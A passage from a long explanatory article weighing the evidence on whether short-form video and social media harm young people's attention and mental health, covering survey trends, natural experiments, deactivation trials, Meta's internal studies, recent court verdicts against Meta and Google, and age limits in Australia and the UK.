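A researcher who starts testing people after the apps arrive finds scores of 96 and 94 in both histories. Testing a million people would make these figures more precise but would not show which history had happened. A two-week trial might not show it either, because people who stop watching for two weeks won't improve if the harm is lasting or if there was no harm.

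Scores from before the apps would show whether attention had fallen, but not why. Over the same years, schools closed during the pandemic and more children got smartphones. Researchers would therefore also need a group that never had the apps, to estimate the change that would have happened anyway:

effect = (change with the apps) − (change without the apps)

Suppose average scores fell from 100 to 95 in places with the apps and from 100 to 98 in places without them. The effect of the apps would be −5 − (−2) = −3 points, provided scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both. Two of the four averages come from before the launch, so nobody can collect them now.

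Large new studies don't solve this problem. For example, Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026) describes a study, published in JAMA Pediatrics in November 2026, that followed 10,048 young people in southern China. The study measured viewing each year from 2022 to 2024, and its outcomes were emotional and behavioural difficulties and self-harm. At the first assessment, 36% of participants already watched a great deal, showed signs of addictive use, or both. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had launched in 2016, when the youngest participants were about four. The study can show what followed further use, but it has no baseline from before the apps.

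An unexposed group is also hard to find now. Teenagers who never watch short videos are unusual in other ways, and they share classrooms with people who do. Parents watch too. In one Chinese survey that Ebster and colleagues describe, children's attention problems were linked slightly more strongly to their parents' heavy scrolling than to their own viewing. If a distracted parent or classmate affects a child's attention, even a child without a phone is partly exposed.

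Old test results could fill part of the gap if similar people took the same test before the apps spread. They might show whether attention had changed, but attributing the change to short videos would still require a comparison group. Without earlier results or a comparison group, the feedback delay for the total effect is indefinite. Researchers can still test whether watching less helps people now, and a platform could act on the result without knowing how much attention its users had already lost.

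## Social media and young people's mental health: fifteen years of evidence and a live dispute

Surveys of teenagers' moods, unlike tests of their attention, began before social media. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has surveyed high-school students every two years for more than 35 years. Researchers therefore know that young Americans began to report more depression and anxiety as social media spread, and they have argued about the cause ever since.

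### A long rise and a recent fall

Accounts differ on when the rise began. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, place it in the mid-2000s and note that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year grew by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and author of *The Anxious Generation*, dates it to around 2012, when smartphones were becoming common. He argued this in a 2024 debate with Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, which Carr and Somers summarize. Odgers is one of his leading critics, but she agreed that the problem was real, and both were most worried about girls.

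CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) gives the most recent figures for high-school students:

| Year | Persistently sad or hopeless | Seriously considered suicide | Attempted suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30% | 18% | 9% |
| 2017 | 31% | 17% | 7% |
| 2019 | 37% | 19% | 9% |
| 2021 | 42% | 22% | 10% |
| 2023 | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| 2025 | 33% | 14% | 6% |

Sadness among teenagers was already rising before the pandemic. It has since fallen below its 2019 level but remains above its 2015 level. Nearly three in five girls reported it in 2021, according to Fox 5 NY's *Sadness, hopelessness in teens may be improving, CDC finds*. In 2025, 43% of girls and 24% of boys did.

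A second federal survey shows a similar fall. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year dropped from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, according to KFF's *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders*. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the survey, puts it at 15.1% for 2025. But the agency changed its method and, as CBS News reports, warns against comparing recent results with those from before 2021. The survey therefore can't show how the recent fall compares in size with the earlier rise.

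The fall is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory that social media caused the rise. In 2024 nearly a third of American teenagers still told the Pew Research Center that they were on at least one platform "almost constantly". If heavy use alone set the level of sadness, sadness should not have dropped by nine points in four years. The end of the pandemic must explain some of the drop, but it probably doesn't explain why sadness is now lower than in 2019. Social media could still have done harm in the 2010s that other influences have since outweighed, or that teenagers have learned to avoid.

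Changes in reporting have probably exaggerated the rise without creating it. In the debate, Odgers pointed out that the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, had made yearly screening for depression and anxiety routine, especially for girls. She added that definitions in psychiatrists' diagnostic manual had changed and that young people had become more willing to talk about their mental health. More screening raises the number of diagnoses but doesn't directly change what students write on the CDC's questionnaire, though greater openness could. Neither easily explains the rise in girls' suicides, which Odgers herself cites as clear evidence of a crisis, and it would be odd if teenagers had suddenly become less open after 2021.

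Haidt responded to the screening argument by saying that suicide rates also rose from about 2010 in Scandinavia, where no American health law applied. Many non-Western countries saw no such increase, which he attributes to Western teenagers having more free time to spend on their phones. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, add evidence from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

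A decline in nearly every country suggests a worldwide cause, but Haidt must also explain why suicides rose mainly in the West. *happiness and social media* (2026), a reposted summary by the World Happiness Report's editors, raises a similar difficulty. Young people have become less happy relative to adults in some countries but not in the rest of the world, where social media are just as common. Local conditions may affect how much harm social media do, in which case timing alone can't identify social media as the cause.

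### Correlations and the order of events

Most researchers have compared teenagers who use social media a lot with those who use it little. The psychologist Jean Twenge found that heavier users were more likely to have depression, anxiety and other disorders, and Sherwood News' *Inside the debate over Jonathan Haidt’s The Anxious Generation* quotes Haidt citing this finding. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used some of the same surveys but reached a very different conclusion, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' well-being. The podcast Your Parenting Mojo's *The Anxious Generation Review (Part 2)* mentions the comparison with eating potatoes that made this result famous.

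A share of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, since the share is the square of the correlation. If use and well-being both follow bell curves, about 52% of the heavier-using half has below-average well-being, compared with 48% of the lighter-using half, a difference too small to notice in a classroom.

Haidt objects that such analyses lump social media together with every other use of a screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra hour a day on social media lowers a well-being score by one point, while television and messaging have no effect. If only a third of each extra hour of screen time goes to social media, researchers who record total screen time will find a loss of a third of a point per hour, which is accurate for screen time overall but understates the effect of social media by a factor of three.

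Better measurement would still not show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. Odgers argues that 90% of the studies cannot separate cause from effect, and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media in more harmful ways. According to *The Anxious Generation wants to save teens*, her 2020 review of 40 earlier studies found no cause-and-effect relationship. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book for Nature, Odgers (2024) calls the book's claim of an epidemic caused by technology "not supported by science".

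Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can test whether heavier social media use comes before more depression, as Haidt's hypothesis predicts. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in After Babel, the newsletter Haidt founded, uses six such studies to compare his hypothesis with Odgers's.

Two more very large studies came out in January 2026, both described in Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), an article hostile to Haidt. In one, researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 children aged 11 to 14 over three school years. When children increased their use of social media, their symptoms of anxiety and depression did not increase the following year. This was true of boys and girls, and of active chatting as well as passive scrolling. The result is strong evidence against a large, lasting effect on the average child,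 but weaker evidence about effects that come and go within a year, or about children who differ greatly from the average.

The other study followed more than 100,000 Australian adolescents for three years and found that moderate users of social media had higher well-being than both the heaviest users and non-users. In the last three years of school, the odds of low well-being were 3.00 times as high for non-users as for moderate users among boys, and 1.79 times as high among girls. If 10% of moderate users had low well-being, so would 25% of the boys and about 17% of the girls who used no social media.

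Opening an account wouldn't necessarily help those boys. A 17-year-old with no social media may already be isolated, and the Australian researchers warn against a causal reading. The U shape also matters because an ordinary correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, so it can be near zero even when use and well-being are clearly related.

Researchers have also begun to study the age at which young people start using social media. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes Australian research published in August that suggests parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restrictions on access. But parents who make a child wait probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so we can't tell from a child's age at first use how much of the benefit comes from waiting.

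A randomized trial gives a reason to distrust all of these comparisons. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compares experimental results with estimates from ordinary survey data on the same people. The survey estimates came from the standard methods, which compare people with each other or the same people over time. They differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants were adults, but the problem applies to both Twenge's correlations and the Manchester result.

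### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages, before opening to the general public in September 2006. The American College Health Association was already surveying students about their mental health, so Braghieri and colleagues matched the survey answers to the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges. The staggered rollout was a natural experiment, because events outside the researchers' control gave some colleges access before others.

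The researchers used the subtraction described in the previous section, with colleges that did not yet have Facebook as the comparison group. They found no sign that the colleges had been diverging before Facebook arrived, which supports the assumption that they would have changed by the same amount without it.

Based on about 360,000 responses, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.065. That is equivalent to the share of students with depression, as measured by a standard questionnaire, rising from 25% to 27%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and similar traits made them more susceptible to mental illness. In that group, diagnoses, therapy for depression and use of antidepressants also increased.

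Braghieri and colleagues think the main reason was unfavourable comparison with other people's lives. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank. The harm grew the longer students were exposed, at least over the first few semesters.

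The researchers also calculated how much of the long rise in severe depression Facebook could explain. Facebook increased the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by 2.96 percentage points, which is 24% of the rise of about 12.15 points between 2000 and 2019. This calculation assumes that students kept using Facebook as much as they did in 2004 and 2005, that its effect on them stayed the same for 15 years, and that the effect did not build up. The researchers' own finding about length of exposure makes the last assumption doubtful. The survey also reworded its depression question in 2008, so they had to adjust the trend for the break.

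This study of early Facebook is some of the best causal evidence that social media harmed young people. But as Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed then. Students looked at each other's profiles, and Facebook did not rank what they saw by predicted engagement. The study therefore supports the claim that social media can damage mental health, but not the narrower claim that recommender systems do.

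The result also came 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard, although the harm had shown up within a few semesters and the surveys that recorded it were complete long before 2022. Braghieri and colleagues had a baseline and a comparison group, which researchers who study attention lack. Most of the delay came before anyone had combined the surveys with the dates Facebook reached each college.

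### Five extra weeks away from the apps

In the deactivation experiment before the 2020 US election, which hardly changed people's opinions on political issues, Allcott and colleagues also asked participants how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index. Staying off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041.

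These figures are the effect of about five extra weeks away, because the comparison group also left for the first of the six weeks. The researchers did this so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving social media, which made the two groups less likely to answer differently because of what they thought the researchers wanted. If the first week off had a lasting benefit, the comparison group shared it, and the true effect of leaving is larger than these figures.

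The changes are equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Facebook result is statistically robust. The Instagram result would be significant on its own, but it missed the threshold once the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes in their plan.

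The figure most often quoted in the dispute about girls comes from a subgroup of women aged 18 to 24. Those who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. But this exploratory analysis was not in the researchers' preregistered plan, and a team that examines many subgroups will usually find one that stands out by chance. Concern about Instagram and young women predated the trial, which makes the result more believable, but the differences among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. Confirming the result would take a new trial designed to test it. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people over 35.

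Software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with its substitutes, and it would have shown no effect if all of these apps were equally harmful.

Earlier trials found larger benefits. Seven experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week had an average effect of 0.11 SD, but the largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of only 140 people. Everyone who left Facebook or Instagram in the 2020 trial was at least 18, and less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it. Odgers says in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health.

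Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD. Leaving Instagram for five weeks produced an improvement about 17% as large in users of that age. A sceptic may conclude that most of the rise remains unexplained, while someone who agrees with Haidt may be struck that five weeks without one app made that much difference. Allcott and colleagues warn against both readings, because one person leaving for a few weeks may have quite a different effect from a whole country adopting an app over 15 years.

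*Is this a lot or a little?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, takes the sceptical view and compares the harm to a modest annoyance that comes with a useful service. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* relays the opposite argument that an effect of similar size (0.09 SD), which many scholars would call trivial, could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

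### How an average can hide a harmed minority

Adding up a small effect across millions of people assumes that everyone gets a little of it. Haidt's supporters are often more worried about a few teenagers who are badly affected. Imagine 100,000 teenagers whose scores on a well-being scale have an SD of 20 points. Social media lower the scores of 5% of them by one SD and do nothing to the rest. The average effect is:

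0.05 × 1 SD + 0.95 × 0 SD = 0.05 SD

That is one point on the scale. In a second invented population, social media lower everyone's score by one point.

| | 5% lose 20 points | Everyone loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 point | 1 point |
| Teenagers who lose 20 points | 5,000 | 0 |
| Extra teenagers below the line that used to mark the lowest 5% | about 1,050 | about 540 |

The last row assumes that the distribution is a bell curve and that the vulnerable group was otherwise typical. If those 5,000 teenagers were already unhappy, many more of them would cross the threshold.

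A trial that compares only averages can't distinguish these populations. By the formula in the first section, it would need about 6,300 people per group to detect either effect. If researchers knew in advance who the vulnerable 5% were, a trial of only those people would need 16 per group. Researchers can't yet identify them that well, so finding out who is vulnerable may be more useful than running larger trials on everyone.

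Benefits to some teenagers can also hide harm to others in an average. If 10% of teenagers lost one SD and 5% gained one SD, the average loss would still be 0.05 SD. In internal Meta research cited by Haidt and Rausch, a third of teenage girls with body image problems said Instagram made them worse, but 22% said it made them feel better about their bodies. Odgers argues that teenagers with marginalized identities may gain a lot from finding supportive communities online.

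A small average effect could hide serious harm to a minority, but it isn't evidence of such harm, since the same is true of almost any product. The evidence that such a group exists is mixed. In the college study, the most susceptible students suffered most. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, neither the heaviest users nor people who started out in a worse emotional state benefited detectably more than others. The result for young women on Instagram points to a vulnerable group, but it is exploratory.

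### Kinds of harm and the cost of leaving alone

Haidt and Rausch also object that research on hours of use leaves out much of the harm. They distinguish indirect harms, such as gradually increasing depression, from direct ones, such as bullying and sexual approaches by strangers. Arturo Béjar, who led internal research at Instagram before becoming a whistleblower, surveyed more than 200,000 users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and 28% had witnessed bullying.

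These harms are common but not diffuse, because each one is an incident that the victim can report the same day, so a company does not need a trial with thousands of people to learn about them. Haidt and Rausch argue that direct harm on this scale is evidence that social media have worsened mental health across the population. That is plausible, but it does not show how much of the rise in depression came from such incidents.

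Meta also had a warning about the slower harms. One internal report stated that "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression", though teenagers' opinions can't establish the cause of a national trend. People also seem to judge the platforms very differently. In a poll that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never existed, compared with 34% for Instagram and 15% for YouTube. YouTube also fills its pages with recommendations, so recommender systems alone don't explain the regret.

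Quitting a platform alone may be quite different from quitting along with everyone else. A teenager who deletes Instagram escapes its comparisons but may also miss the plans her friends make there. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When students imagined that most others on campus would leave too, the average dropped below zero, meaning they would pay for it to happen.

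This suggests that a deactivation experiment could understate the benefit of a whole school leaving, because the participants' friends all stay. However, students' willingness to pay does not measure depression, and the college study gives some evidence against a large difference between leaving alone and leaving together. It measured the effect on whole campuses, including students who never joined, and found an increase in severe depression of 0.07 SD. A 2018 experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook found a change of 0.09 SD in how depressed they felt. Braghieri and colleagues say the similarity is consistent with harm that comes mainly from a person's own use, but they caution that the two studies covered different people and different versions of Facebook.

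### How much proof each side wants

Researchers disagree partly about what the evidence has to show. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt acknowledges that his critics don't call social media harmless but consider the evidence too weak for his claim. Haidt and Rausch therefore separate the question of whether social media are safe for adolescents now from whether they caused the rise in adolescent mental illness in the 2010s. For the first question, they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial and accept the more probable answer. They argue that millions of children will have suffered avoidable illness if the critics are wrong, whereas an error on their own part will have made children wait until 16 for an account unnecessarily.

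Odgers thinks a false alarm would do more harm than that. She fears that blaming social media will draw attention away from the real causes, and that bans will push teenagers into less regulated parts of the internet. According to Platformer, her alternative explanation centres on distress among adults. Deaths of parents from overdoses more than doubled in the United States between 2011 and 2021, and the mental health of caregivers is among the strongest predictors of how children do. But neither American overdoses nor an American health law can explain a rise in Scandinavia.

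*World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) printed Haidt and Rausch's chapter directly before one that urges caution in basing policy on such evidence. The report also found that, across 47 countries, the difference in life satisfaction between students with a low and a high sense of belonging at school was six times as large as the difference between heavy and light users of social media (reproduced in CommBox, *World Happiness Report 2026*). This finding is also correlational, and the two factors may not be separate. If phones make students lonelier at school, some of the effect of social media will appear as an effect of belonging.

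Each side's objections indicate what would change its mind. Odgers mainly objects that heavier use does not seem to predict later depression and that nobody has tested what happens when teenagers give up social media. Repeated cohort studies in which heavy use came before depression would answer the first objection, and a large trial in which teenagers gave up social media and became less depressed would answer the second. Haidt has accepted that which came first is a fair test, so results like Manchester's should count against him as they accumulate. He and Rausch also concede that studies run today can't on their own settle what caused a trend that began more than a decade ago.

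Haidt's argument about peer groups also implies that teenagers should benefit more from leaving social media together than alone. Age limits now offer a chance to test this. If teenagers get around the limits, as Odgers expects, a disappointing result would not refute Haidt. An improvement would also be hard to interpret, because the share of American students reporting sadness fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2025. If a country introduced an age limit during such a fall, researchers would need to compare it with a similar country without one to find out whether the limit had helped.

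## Courts and age limits: acting before the science was settled

Courts and governments have begun to act on social media's possible harm to young people's mental health while researchers still disagree about its effects. In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta, and one of them also found against Google, which owns YouTube. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on ten platforms in December 2025, and the UK plans a similar limit for spring 2027. The lawsuits have also made public some of Meta's own research, which helps show how early the company knew of possible harm.

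### Project Mercury

U.S. school districts are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. In November 2025 their lawyers filed a brief that quotes internal Meta documents about a study called Project Mercury. Meta began the study in 2019 to examine how its apps affected polarization, news consumption and well-being, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

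The plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result internally as tainted by press coverage of the company. One staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

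Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gives a different reason for ending the work. He says the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could remove the effect of participants' expectations, and that it failed, showing only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving.

Stone's objection describes a real difficulty. Nobody can leave Facebook without noticing, so these experiments cannot use a placebo. In the trial that blocked mobile internet, even people who were still waiting for their block reported fewer lapses of attention. The objection applies to every deactivation experiment, but researchers can reduce the problem. In the deactivation experiment before the 2020 US election, the comparison group also left for a week, and the experiment still found a small benefit. The direction of the effect Mercury found is therefore probably right. The strength of its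 evidence is harder to judge, because the documents behind the brief were not public when the lawyers filed it and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

If Meta had published the result in 2020, regulators would have known that the company's own research agreed with the public studies. Scientists would have gained little, since Stone says those studies had already found the same thing. The allegation about Congress is weaker than it sounds, because a study of people who left Facebook does not necessarily measure harm to teenage girls.

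### Project Daisy

In the same period Meta tested a remedy for a suspected harm, teenagers' anxiety about how many likes their posts received. The prototype, called Project Daisy, let people see the like counts on their own posts but not on anyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from two research centres at the Harvard Kennedy School, reconstructs the test from the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed.

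Instagram users who tried hiding like counts cared less about likes and reported benefits for themselves and others, although they found it harder to tell which posts were popular. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9%) and clicks on advertisements by 0.9% (±0.3%). On Facebook, which ran the test only in Australia, teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had never worried much about likes.

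Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram in March 2020, but called it a judgment call. They advised dropping it on Facebook, where teenagers made up only about 5% of users. The company then considered blocking the Instagram launch because the change had missed commercial targets. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on.

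Instagram explained that some people liked not seeing the counts and others found it annoying, which agrees with the tests. But one participant had been relieved that nobody else would see when a post flopped, and a setting that each user turns on separately probably provides less of that relief. The test also measured the cost in percentages with margins of error, while the only evidence of the benefit was survey answers. Nobody could say how much relief from anxiety would justify losing 1% of revenue.

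Daisy was a small change, and nobody knows whether hiding likes would have prevented any depression. But in early 2020 Meta had a cheap remedy with some evidence behind it, and the company did not delay it to learn more about the harm.

### Two juries and two questions

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers call her Kaley. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she joined Instagram at 11. The jurors had to decide whether the companies were negligent and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. She did not have to prove that social media were the only or main cause.

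The judge's instructions also kept the content of posts and videos out of the case, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users publish. Kaley's lawyers instead attacked the design of the apps, including endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. According to an internal memo they showed the jury, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

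Meta's lawyers pointed to abuse at home mentioned in Kaley's medical records, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers said she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

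The verdict partly concerns recommender systems, because a recommender system fills an endless feed. But jurors could consider only the features that kept Kaley scrolling, not whether the software had chosen posts that were bad for her.

A day earlier, in a case about child predators on Facebook and Instagram, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. It found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection laws by misleading people about how safe its platforms were. The verdict did not depend on whether social media cause depression.

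Meta and Google both said in March that they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. The New Mexico case was due to enter a second phase in May, in which a judge would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and owed more money. The state's attorney general also wanted the court to make Meta change its apps. The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, or test case, for about 2,000 similar lawsuits by parents and school districts. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $12 billion.

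### Why one person's harm and a population's need different proof

A small effect on a population is nearly useless as evidence about one person. In the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, the estimated effect was equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. Of every 27 depressed students, 25 would have been depressed anyway. If Facebook protected nobody from depression, the chance that it made the difference for a randomly chosen depressed student is:

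(27 − 25) / 27 ≈ 7%

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures alone, all 27 students would lose, even though Facebook had harmed two of them. The chance that a product caused a particular student's harm exceeds 50% only if the product more than doubles the risk, and the estimated effect of early Facebook is far smaller than that.

A jury also hears evidence about the individual plaintiff. Kaley testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes and constantly compared herself with others. Such evidence can give a jury reason to think harm far more likely in her case than in the average one, and the "substantial factor" test allows for causes other than the apps. The jury still could not observe how she would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, a comparison that a randomized trial estimates for a group.

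The verdict also can't be used to estimate harm across the population, because people who sue are not a random sample of users. If the average effect is tiny but a minority of users are badly harmed, a court can recognize some of those people one at a time, but slowly. The Los Angeles verdict came about 14 years after Kaley first used YouTube.

### Australia's limit after three months

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch videos without an account on platforms that don't require a login.

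Companies restricted access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and had removed another 310,000 by the end of March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. The totals are large, but one child can have several accounts, and can open another after losing one.

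*Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by the regulator eSafety, gives a better measure. eSafety questioned children and their parents just before the limit took effect and again in March and April. The results cover 803 children aged 10 to 15 who took part both times.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
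| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use (among children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the limit still had one afterwards. About 13% of all the children surveyed had lost every account, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3% of all those surveyed had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

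Few children had to do anything elaborate to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some children could repeat the same age check until they passed.

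A separate study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents and had a similar result. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The ban didn't apply to the older group, so the difference may be an early sign of an effect, but the sample is small.

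eSafety's survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general well-being. About 65% of the children said the limit had made no difference to them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. eSafety considers it too early to judge whether the policy works, and its figures support this, since so few children had stopped using the platforms. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the first survey took place around the end of the school year and the second during term. This may be why children reported more homework, and it could also have raised or lowered their mood.

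eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating. It acknowledges the risk of bias, and brought in Stanford University's Social Media Lab to help design the study and review the report.

The Australian government has blamed the companies and prepared to take five services to court: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. No case had been filed by 20 October, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview, describes new powers for the regulator to demand documents and question current and former employees. Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts and wants phone operating systems or app stores to check ages for every app. In November, Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law itself, one from a rights group and one from Reddit (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears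 challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

### The British limit as an experiment

The UK plans to bar under-16s from social media in spring 2027 and is considering further restrictions for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research. Wellcome is spending £9.3 million on ten studies of the policy, which are expected to include more than 300,000 participants (EconoTimes, *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children*, 2026). Researchers will track the participants' mental health, sleep and friendships across Wales, England and Scotland (Nation.Cymru, *Welsh youngsters to take part in study of under-16s social media ban*, 2026).

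One of the ten studies will question 4,000 children and their parents before and after the limit begins. It combines four long-running projects, one of which recruited pregnant women in north-west England between 2006 and 2008 and has followed their families since, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026).

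Researchers who study short videos and attention never had this chance to measure people beforehand. The British baseline will describe children who grew up with social media, so researchers can use it to measure the effect of taking the platforms away, but not how the platforms had already affected the children. The experiment on X is a reason to distinguish the two effects, because switching its algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on.

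A national limit could also test the idea that teenagers benefit more if they leave together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that time away from the feed improves a girl's well-being by 0.10 SD, but missing the plans her friends make there lowers it by 0.06 SD. She gains 0.04 SD if she leaves alone, as in a deactivation experiment, but the full 0.10 SD if her whole class leaves, because her friends then make their plans somewhere else.

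This works only if the class really leaves. In Australia the share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If only that many children leave, most of their friends are still online, so each of them gains 0.04 SD and the average for all children rises by:

0.044 × 0.04 SD ≈ 0.0018 SD

The formula in the first section gives a sample of about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, and about five million per group to detect 0.0018 SD. Surveying the same children twice reduces these numbers, but not by nearly enough. If evasion were as common as in Australia, even a study of 300,000 participants would probably detect no effect. That result would be fair evidence about the law as enforced, but almost no evidence about what happens when a whole class gives up social media.

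Comparing children who obey the limit with children who evade it would not reliably measure the limit's effect, since the two groups probably differ in their parents, their friends and how much they want to be online. A limit that starts everywhere on the same day also leaves no obvious comparison group. Teenagers just over 16 are the closest match, but they have friends under 16, and the UK may restrict them as well.

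A trial in Bradford avoids some of these difficulties by randomly assigning groups of pupils. It will include about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 30 secondary schools, according to Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health*. Born in Bradford's *The IRL Trial* lists Amy Orben as one of the trial's two leaders and April 2028 as its end date. When friends are in the same group, the trial can detect benefits that depend on them leaving social media together.

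The price is precision, because pupils at the same school resemble each other and each one adds less information. Suppose the trial assigned whole schools, with about 133 pupils in each, and differences between schools accounted for 2% of the variation in mental health. The 4,000 pupils would then be worth:

4,000 / (1 + 132 × 0.02) ≈ 1,100 pupils assigned individually

The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would rise from 0.09 to 0.17 SD, although adjusting for pupils' earlier answers would lower it. The trial could still detect a large benefit of leaving together, but not a small one. If the measurements continue after spring 2027, the national limit will also apply to the pupils in the comparison group.

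### Whether to act before the results

In the University of Glasgow's *First phase of governmental project to understand impact of smartphones*, Orben, who also led a British government project on smartphones and children, called the evidence "fairly limited" but acknowledged the time pressure on the government. Supporters of a limit can reply that waiting has drawbacks too. eSafety will collect its last planned survey at the end of 2027, when a child who was 14 at the start will be 16 and no longer covered. Fewer children on the platforms could also mean fewer sexual approaches from strangers, however the dispute about depression is resolved. eSafety's three-month survey did not measure this.

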